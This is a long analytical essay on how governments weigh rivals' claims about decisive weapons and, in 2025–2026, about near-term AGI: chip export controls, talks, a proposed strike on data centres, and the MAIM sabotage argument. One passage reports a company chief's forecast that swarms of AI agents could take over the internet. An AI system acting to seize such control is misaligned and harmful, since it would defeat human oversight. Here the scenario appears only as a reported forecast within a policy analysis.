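On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash of light off southern Africa, the usual sign of an atmospheric nuclear explosion. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel. A panel appointed by the White House concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, while the Naval Research Laboratory concluded that it was. In February 1980 President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that American scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. Carter may have had less doubt in private than his government expressed in public.

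Pakistan and Israel were American partners, so these cases are weaker evidence about rivals. But a project described in the CIA's journal also included North Korea among the cases in which officials set evidence aside. They did so when they had other priorities or thought they could not stop the programme, and either reason could apply even if they believed the evidence.

### What leaders notice and what their services count

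Leaders and their intelligence services may also disagree because they look at different evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), an article by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo related to her book *Knowing the Adversary*, examines how both groups judged an adversary's long-term political intentions. The research used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials.

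Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge a rival. The first two are that they look at changes in its military strength or at costly actions such as an invasion or a binding treaty. The third, which Yarhi-Milo calls the selective attention thesis, is that leaders rely on information that is vivid or fits their own theories, while intelligence services rely on what they are expert at tracking, usually weapons.

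In 1977 Carter and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviet Union was at worst opportunistic. When Soviet forces intervened in Ethiopia the next year, only the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw a larger design. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind, partly because it was a costly act and partly because he felt betrayed by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, after what had seemed a frank meeting in Vienna that June. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive. None of the three based his judgement of Soviet intentions on the large Soviet arms build-up. American intelligence agencies disagreed with one another about those intentions, but all argued from estimates of Soviet military power.

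Ronald Reagan's view of the Soviet Union softened between 1987 and 1988. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev's political reforms helped change his mind and that of his secretary of state, George Shultz. Reagan had also come to like and trust Gorbachev over four summits, and he gave this great weight. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who had less contact with Soviet leaders, never changed his mind. The intelligence agencies did not revise their view until mid-1989. Five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they published an estimate that still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

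The third case is Britain before the Second World War. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word", although other ministers pointed to Hitler's record of broken promises. Chamberlain gave up on him only in March 1939, when Hitler occupied Czechoslovakia and so broke an assurance he had given Chamberlain personally. The Chiefs of Staff, who had been counting troops and aircraft, estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

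The evidence for selective attention is strong for the leaders in all three cases. Costly actions explain some of their changes of mind, and military strength explains few. The evidence about the intelligence services is weaker in the British case, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the Chiefs of Staff would have concentrated on weapons anyway. Leaders often ignore their experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo, and the experts sometimes defer to them. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, recalled having to concede that Carter might understand Brezhnev better than he did, because Carter had met him.

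Yarhi-Milo's findings apply only loosely to claims about new technology, because the study covered judgements of intentions, looked only at Western democracies, and did not try to establish who was right. But they suggest how a true claim could fail to convince both intelligence services and leaders. A service organised to count missiles may have nothing to count, and a leader may have seen no vivid evidence. In 2007, photographs from inside the Syrian reactor were far more convincing than two years of overhead surveillance, though they also contained more information.

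### Who owns the technical question

Governments often leave it unclear who should decide whether a strange device could work. Cherwell and Jones gave British ministers conflicting scientific advice about the German rocket. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises Houghton's argument that American atomic intelligence succeeded against Germany because General Groves controlled all of it, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody had the same control. But Americans overestimated the German programme despite this central control, and Groves's men could follow Allied armies to the evidence, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union.

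American agencies had a similar dispute in 2002 over aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy doubted this, and the tubes turned out to be for rockets. The official estimate adopted the CIA's view but recorded the dissent. The Department of Energy still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, so asking the right experts about the tubes would not have been enough to prevent that mistake.

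Secrecy can keep reports from the people best able to judge them. While analysts were drafting the same estimate, senior officials withheld from them reports from a highly placed Iraqi source, apparently the foreign minister. According to Jervis, the reports made these officials more confident. Secrecy also hampered the search for a German bomb in the 1940s.

Agencies may also have budgets at stake. The American air force stood to gain from belief in a missile gap, and Soviet ministries from alarm about SDI. An agency might gain from doubt if a rival's invention would make its weapons obsolete, but the cases here include no clear example. Yarhi-Milo found that bureaucratic interests sometimes affected estimates of the Soviet Union. However, Vance and Weinberger kept defending their opposing views long after they had left office, when they had no department to protect.

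A government's last intelligence mistake often shapes how it responds to the next warning. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than American analysts had thought. Analysts who remembered this were more willing to believe the worst about Iraq in 2002. After their 2002 estimate proved wrong, American officials wanted more proof about Syria.

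### How often estimates of nuclear programmes were wrong

Researchers disagree about whether American analysts more often overestimate or underestimate nuclear programmes. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates by American, British, and West and East German intelligence. The American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the German ones were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. For example, the CIA missed Israel's reactor at Dimona, and other services did worse, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*.

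Alexander Montgomery, also a political scientist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the direction of the errors. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery reviewed American analyses of sixteen countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that the United States had overestimated nine of them. Montgomery thought that existing policy often distorted the analysis, and that warnings about North Korea grew more ominous as relations with it worsened. The research began as *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that described an uneven record with errors in both directions. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a later version, *Misestimation*, in 2014.

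The two results can both be true, because Bollfrass counted estimates and Montgomery counted countries. Analysts write many estimates about each country, so they could be right in most of them and still overestimate most countries' nuclear progress at some point. Easy cases also raise the share of estimates that are correct. If 90 of 100 estimates concern countries that are not building a bomb, an analyst who always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time and will miss every programme.

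The direction of an error can also depend on what the researcher counts. In early 1963 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China and Israel had done so by then, India tested a device the next year, and South Africa built bombs later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never did, although all four had the industry to try. The forecast looks fairly accurate if the researcher counts the countries that could have built weapons, but too high if the researcher counts only those that did.

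Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from early failures.

Bollfrass's result best supports the idea that governments discount real progress. But it concerns analysts, and leaders can credit a rival with more progress than their analysts do, as Begin did in 1981 and Trump did in 2025.

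### Evidence that the public can see

A leader who believes a claim may still need to convince a parliament, voters and allies, but intelligence services often can't publish their best evidence without exposing its source. Convincing them became harder after February 2003, when US secretary of state Colin Powell presented the United Nations with intelligence on Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong.

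In August 2013 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government had carried out a chemical attack near Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron asked Parliament to support military action in principle, but admitted that he could not be completely certain. He lost by 285 votes to 272, and several members cited Iraq. Cameron wanted to punish an attack that had already happened, and a preventive case would have been harder to prove.

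Allies may doubt good evidence too. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States published detailed warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. Kent had made a similar mistake about Cuba. The legal standard for acting preventively is higher still, because proof that a device exists does not show that an attack is imminent.

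Some leaders act without meeting these standards. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran without a vote in Congress and despite the public testimony of its director of national intelligence. The need for public proof probably limits a leader who depends on votes, ground troops or allied bases much more than one who orders a short air raid.

### When the same habits produce belief

Analysts who already fear a rival may be more inclined to believe in a threat. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, writes in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that intelligence officers at times leaned towards the worst plausible case when they estimated Soviet forces. They thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to building more forces than needed. Garthoff adds that they seldom considered that Soviet programmes might partly be reactions to American ones, in which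 case the extra forces could increase the danger.

Leaders can also want a threat to be real. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* gives the example of President Lyndon Johnson, who did not welcome the CIA's reassurance that other countries would not fall if South Vietnam did, because it would have weakened the case for the war. Kaufmann, in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that the Bush administration was able to exaggerate the Iraqi threat partly because it controlled which intelligence the public saw.

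*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest study of officials' judgements. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgements of how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were overconfident in both cases, but more so when they thought a statement was true.

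In the earlier example, an attack costing 5 made sense once p passed 20%. An official who put p at 10% would decline to attack, even though statements that these officials rated at 10% were true more than 20% of the time.

Friedman also tested how wording affects officials' estimates. Some officials estimated the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives. It seems to favour whichever statement people are considering, so an official might overrate both the chance that a rival has a bomb and the chance that it is still years away. Friedman treats these quick survey answers as evidence of intuition. An earlier study that Friedman cites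 found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident.

A government that fears a rival can still either underestimate or overestimate it. American analysts feared the Soviet Union in both 1949 and 1959, but they expected its first bomb too late and later greatly overestimated its missile force. By 1959, the Soviet bomb and Sputnik had surprised them, and it had become hard to think of Soviet science as backward.

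A government is probably more likely to disbelieve a rival's claim when it looks down on the rival's abilities, its own experts have tried and failed to do the same thing, the last alarm was false, or believing the claim would require a sacrifice. It is probably more likely to believe too readily when the rival is hostile and has proved its ability, the government has recently been surprised, and the people proposing a response would benefit from it. Experiments support the idea that people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence through their existing beliefs, but the evidence for these conditions comes mostly from a few famous cases, which differ in many other ways.

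In 1941, Soviet leaders distrusted the British and knew that Britain had excellent physicists, yet Beria thought the reports of atomic research might be bait. Distrust may therefore make a leader more likely to believe evidence that a rival tried to hide, but also more likely to dismiss evidence that the rival could have planted.

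## How have governments reacted so far to claims that AGI is near?

Beria had to judge stolen reports about a project the Americans were hiding, but AI companies now say publicly, in essays, interviews and investor documents, that something like AGI is near. Chinese and American officials have responded with statements, trade controls and talks, most of which would make sense even for a government that thought AGI was decades away.

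### How these claims differ from earlier ones

A government that boasts of a missile usually wants to frighten its rivals, but an AI company that says AGI is near mostly wants to attract customers, staff and money. America's four largest cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), and investors will keep paying for that only if they expect enormous returns. The companies have also used the danger of losing an AGI race to China to argue for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data, according to The Wire China, a business magazine.

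Some of AI companies' claims carry legal risk if they are false. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026, and American law makes a company liable for materially false statements in such a filing. This gives Anthropic a good reason not to inflate its sales figures but a weaker reason not to exaggerate dangers, because shareholders may sue over a risk the company omitted but seldom sue over one it exaggerated.

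There is no agreed test for AGI. Radioactive dust detected in September 1949 showed that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, but no single event would settle whether a company had built AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI and its backer Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any OpenAI announcement that it had reached AGI, since parts of their contract depended on it. At a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised, participants thought that definitions based on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes.

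A foreign government can test much of the technology itself. The CIA could not visit Soviet missile factories in 1959, but anyone with a bank card can try the models that American companies sell. Laboratories keep their strongest models private, however, so an official in Beijing can know very well what American AI could do a few months ago but still have to rely on companies' claims about what it can do today. Testing current models also cannot settle the most alarming forecasts, which concern models that nobody has built yet.

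### What the laboratories say, and what outsiders have found

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he predicted that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet unless researchers agreed to slow down. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that his company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might fail.

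Each of the three statements uses a particular ability, rather than AGI, as its milestone, and two give dates, so outsiders will find them easier to prove wrong than a promise of AGI "soon". Amodei's forecast ends in September 2027, but if developers slow down, nobody will learn whether he was right.

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Its November 2026 paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, rates tasks by the time a skilled person would need for them. In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks of about an hour half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly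 seven weeks of full-time work.

Such an extrapolation may fail. The tasks are also largely software tasks, so they provide little direct evidence about the other kinds of work that definitions of AGI include. But they are relevant to Altman's target, since much AI research consists of writing and testing software.

METR also examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. An outsider with unusual access has confirmed part of what Anthropic says, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might help other developers go faster. The United States had the same problem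 in the Cold War, when proving that it could track Soviet submarines would have shown the Soviet navy what to fix. Foreign officials can read METR's conclusion, but they have to trust an American organisation for the evidence.

### What Beijing says about AGI

In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, used four ways of interpreting China's behaviour to examine whether and how far it is pursuing AGI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the report on 27 August 2026. Stokes concluded that China's approach is probably best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

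Other observers make firmer claims about China's aims, but they disagree. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to exploit AI as a general-purpose technology. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, concluded that the Chinese party-state now considers AGI both attainable and necessary, and that it has combined this aim with spreading AI through the economy.

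Brookings and Jamestown disagree partly about whose statements matter. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a stage on the way to superintelligence, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long named AGI as his company's goal. Brookings treats the two as exceptions in a country where people discuss AGI less. Jamestown treats company behaviour and policy documents together as signs of one state-directed project. But Chinese executives also need to impress investors and recruits, so their speeches are weak evidence about what party leaders think.

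Translation adds to the confusion. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI as Silicon Valley uses the term, or just AI with many uses. Chinese readers can also misread American policy. In an essay for China-US Focus, the scholar Lu Chuanying describes a 2019 order by President Trump as part of a strategy of leadership in AGI. The order, signed more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, dealt with federal AI research, data and workforce training.

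The clearest official reply to a company's claim came on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, when Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The day before, the state-run *Global Times* had called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the remarks ABC News quotes, neither addressed whether AI agents might soon overrun the internet.

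Chinese officials could avoid that question by treating Amodei's forecast as an argument for export controls, since the same essay called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model similarly takes the sender's interests into account when interpreting a message. The officials' silence does not show that they thought the forecast was false. A foreign ministry has no reason to admit publicly that an American company may be about to gain such a power, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

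Later in the year, Beijing announced draft export controls of its own. CNAS thinks they may be a sign that China is retreating from its long support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If so, Chinese officials may now consider their best models too valuable or too dangerous to give away, although they may also want something to trade in negotiations with Washington.

### The quarrel over strikes on data centres

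On 3 September 2026 Stokes spoke about the CNAS report at an online event. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary to stop China from reaching AGI first. The measures he discussed ranged from diplomacy to military strikes on data centres. He acknowledged that such strikes could lead to a full-scale war between the two countries.

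The report's list of recommendations is milder and does not include strikes. Stokes proposes "a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene". He also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

Elsewhere in the report, Stokes does discuss attacks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that a state that had fallen behind might sabotage the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that conventional bombs can destroy a data centre. But a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He was asking officials to plan for a decision he hoped they would not face, as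 Robert Johnson did for the State Department in 1964 when he studied an attack on China's nuclear plants.

Many accounts missed this distinction. A Chinese news item, 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), reported that the think tank had proposed striking Chinese data centres. Its headline cited an AI expert who attributed the talk to American anxiety. 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, also described the strikes as a proposal in *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), but noted that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government.

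The angriest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, who wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases, data centres and the United States itself. He explained that there would be no deterrence unless an attacker expected severe consequences. In the threshold test, he was trying to raise C. The American arms analyst William Hartung called the idea the height of recklessness because both countries have nuclear weapons.

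Both men objected to bombing another nuclear power's buildings, regardless of what the computers inside were doing, and could have said the same if AGI were fifty years away. The quarrel therefore shows how people in both countries would view an attack, which is relevant to whether one will happen, but it is almost no evidence of how seriously either government takes the companies' forecasts.

### Chip controls as preventive action

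The most important American action against Chinese AI so far has been a set of trade restrictions. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment used to make them. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train leading models, so a state that controls the supply can slow a rival without using force.

Officials gave mainly military reasons. The Commerce Department said that China could use the chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that in certain basic technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

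The US administration did not give AGI as a reason for the controls, which predated ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces them to several officials and advisers who had thought about advanced AI for years, including Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human survival at Oxford. It adds that key members of the administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared. Ben Buchanan, another of the group, said in March 2025, after leaving the White House, that he expected systems deserving to be called AGI within a couple of years. The Wire China cites reports that the administration wanted the controls partly to secure a lead in AGI.

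American export controls on chips are good evidence that officials expected AI to shift power, but much weaker evidence that they expected AGI soon. The officials had reason to keep the best chips from the Chinese army even if AGI never arrived, just as the British had reason to bomb Peenemünde even if the German rocket was a hoax.

#### DeepSeek, January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model of the time on several tests. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. Trump, a week into his second term, called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

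Anyone could download DeepSeek's model and try it, so nobody doubted for long that it worked. People argued about what outsiders could not check, such as how much DeepSeek had spent, which chips it had used and whether it had trained the model on the outputs of American models. That last practice, called distillation, was still in dispute in September 2026. The FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless.

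Some people concluded from R1 that the chip controls had failed, and others that Washington should tighten them. The Trump administration first tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In May it dropped a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. By August it was allowing H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In 2026 it let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 in return for 25%. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) cites two analysts who warned that this threatened a key American advantage.

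#### What the relaxation suggests

In September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he had already agreed to sell better chips to China. One explanation is that his officials believed AI was important but doubted that a ban would work. They argued that a ban pushed Chinese firms to buy from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, and that sales would keep those firms dependent on American technology. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives their doubts some support. It estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to roughly two or three, despite the controls. Smuggling also weakens the controls. In the threshold test, the officials had lowered s, the chance that the action would succeed, and may not have changed p.

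This explanation is incomplete. If the officials had also thought that AGI was a year or two away and would be decisive, they would have valued even a few months of delay far more than a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales. Their willingness to sell suggests that they doubted AGI was that close, or doubted that the first country to build it would gain very much.

China does not seem to be acting as if AGI were near either. In August 2025 Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20 chip, soon after Washington had agreed to allow its sale. A government that believed it was near the end of a race to AGI would presumably want every good chip it could buy. Beijing seems to have cared more about ending its reliance on American suppliers. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to be sure the other cannot hold a technological "chokepoint" over it.

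### Promises, talks and money

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?*. American officials now use the term for chatbots as well as for machines smarter than any human, so a foreign reader could mistake the accord's title for proof that Washington believes the boldest forecasts.

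According to Reuters, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These are sensible precautions for a government that expects AI to keep improving and wants outside checks on the companies, but one that expected superintelligence within months would probably have asked for more.

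Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. After they met again in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. In November, in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in written statements from the talks. The incident channel, the most concrete result, would be useful after any serious accident with AI, so setting it up did not require either side to believe in AGI.

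Governments have spent little on AGI compared with companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together they are worth at most $800 million, about 0.1% of what the four big cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. Those companies' plans equal about 2% of American economic output, while the Manhattan Project took 0.4% in its peak year. Because private investors are paying this time, neither the small federal budget nor the companies' much larger spending shows whether Washington believes the claims.

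China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI use, including more than 70% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) presents the United States as betting on the most advanced models and China as betting on putting AI to work. China's approach would still bring benefits if AGI never came, but it would look worse if AGI arrived soon and gave its first owner a lasting lead.

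Preparations for AGI itself are harder to see. Stokes recommended that Washington develop a way to track progress towards AGI, which suggests that he thought it lacked a good one. According to 华侨网, he also said that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to steal technological secrets. As a former official, Stokes may not know about secret plans or may be unable to mention them, so his comments are only modest evidence that the government had made few preparations by the summer of 2026.

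### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Several governments have acted on one claim about what AI can do. On 2 December 2026 the NSA advised the operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use (its explanation is reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British and Australian agencies also urged a faster switch (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*), as did eight technology companies (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*). On 3 December British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and said it posed no immediate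 threat.

The source of the claim became public on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and are withholding their methods. They also said that the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to papers Anthropic had just published on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards.

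CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) points out that nobody has yet publicly named the affected systems or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. At least two governments accepted the claim anyway, although it concerned models that the public cannot use and came from companies with a strong incentive to advertise.

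#### Why officials believed it

A mathematical attack is unusually easy to check. RSA, a common encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to make a number several hundred digits long. If a company says it can do this quickly, an official can give it a new number and multiply the primes it returns. A company without the method has almost no chance of passing. The discoveries may concern something other than factoring, and an attack may be too slow to run at full size, but experts can then try it on a smaller example or check the proof. This evidence is like the weapon test in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, but even harder to fake.

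British officials had a briefing from the Americans and judged the discovery new and valid, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news service. Two competing companies had also reported weaknesses separately, so a mistake by one would not have discredited the whole claim. Both told the government before they told the public, which makes it less likely that they were trying to impress investors.

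#### Why acting on it was easy

The response also took little extra effort. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA had already set a deadline of 1 January for part of the switch to post-quantum systems. Adversaries can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a quantum computer, so the agencies wanted the switch whether or not AI had found anything.

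Suppose that hurrying to adopt new encryption costs 5 and that the protection from quantum computers alone is worth 4. The added benefit of guarding against the weakness AI discovered then only has to be worth 1. If an attack on the old systems would cause a loss of 100, and hurrying would prevent half of it, officials should hurry once they think there is a 2% chance that the weakness is that serious. Unlike an air raid, new encryption gives no other country a reason to retaliate.

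The public reaction fits this reading. The American agencies said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography (quoted in EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026), but still urged speed. Independent experts, who had not seen the discoveries, told Geller (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised businesses to move quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is a costly signal, though a small one for companies of their size.

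The episode is evidence against the view that governments discount everything AI companies tell them, but it is a poor guide to how they will treat forecasts of AGI. The companies were showing their own government a finished result that experts could examine. Officials cannot check a prediction about next year's models by multiplying two numbers, and the companies would not brief a rival government.

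Chinese officials had to judge the same claim from outside, and their most useful evidence was probably the NSA's advice to its own side. An agency is unlikely to disrupt the networks that carry its country's secrets merely to support a company's boast, so the advice is closer to one of Jervis's indices than the companies' statement is. But the NSA had wanted those networks to switch for years, and a sceptic in Beijing could reasonably suspect that it was using the claim to hurry them.

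## Will a rival treat an AGI claim as grounds for attack?

Governments have so far responded to claims about AGI with trade controls, talks and angry statements. Scholars disagree about what a rival would do if it believed the claims. Some expect sabotage or war, while others think a nuclear-armed rival would gain too little from an attack to risk one. Most of them write about how China would react to an American lead, but nearly all their arguments would also apply to the United States if China led.

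### Why some writers expect attack

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage is so easy that MAIM already describes the superpowers' situation.

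Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) hope that the threat of sabotage will stop states from trying to build superintelligence. But the threat is credible only if the rival would recognise a dangerous project and care enough to act. A government that dismisses superintelligence would do neither. The best-known cases of sabotage also give MAIM limited support, since Norway's heavy-water plant in 1943 and Iran's centrifuges in 2009–10 were controlled by enemies without nuclear weapons.

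In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion by criticising the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. They argue that this idea assumes both that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. If both assumptions held and China knew that an American project would soon succeed, they argue, China would have good reason to stop the project before then.

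They add that the advantage would be decisive only if military power leapt suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual gain, and only if the leap eliminated other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. China would therefore have to attack before the Americans finished, and it might hope to keep the war small by using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons.

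Katzke and Futerman reject three ways in which the United States might race to superintelligence without much risk of war. Its rivals might not have "woken up" to superintelligence, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to slow down for safety.

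They conclude that both countries would do better to agree not to build superintelligence. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gets a bleaker result from a game between the United States and China, in which the two end up sabotaging each other if they play only once.

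### Would the rival be well informed?

Katzke and Futerman say that they assume states are well informed and do not argue for it. That is fair in a criticism of people who make the same assumption. But the argument is a good forecast of what China would do only if the assumption is true, and the Soviet leaders of the 1940s are a poor precedent for it. Their spies gave them excellent information, but they acted on it fully only after Hiroshima, and then by building their own bomb.

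The Manhattan Project also contradicts the claim that nobody would race against an unaware rival. The United States kept racing against Germany for more than two years after the Germans had decided against a full-scale project. To race, a state only has to believe that its rival is racing. One government can therefore be convinced that a technology is decisive while its rival is not, and may then race without provoking an attack.

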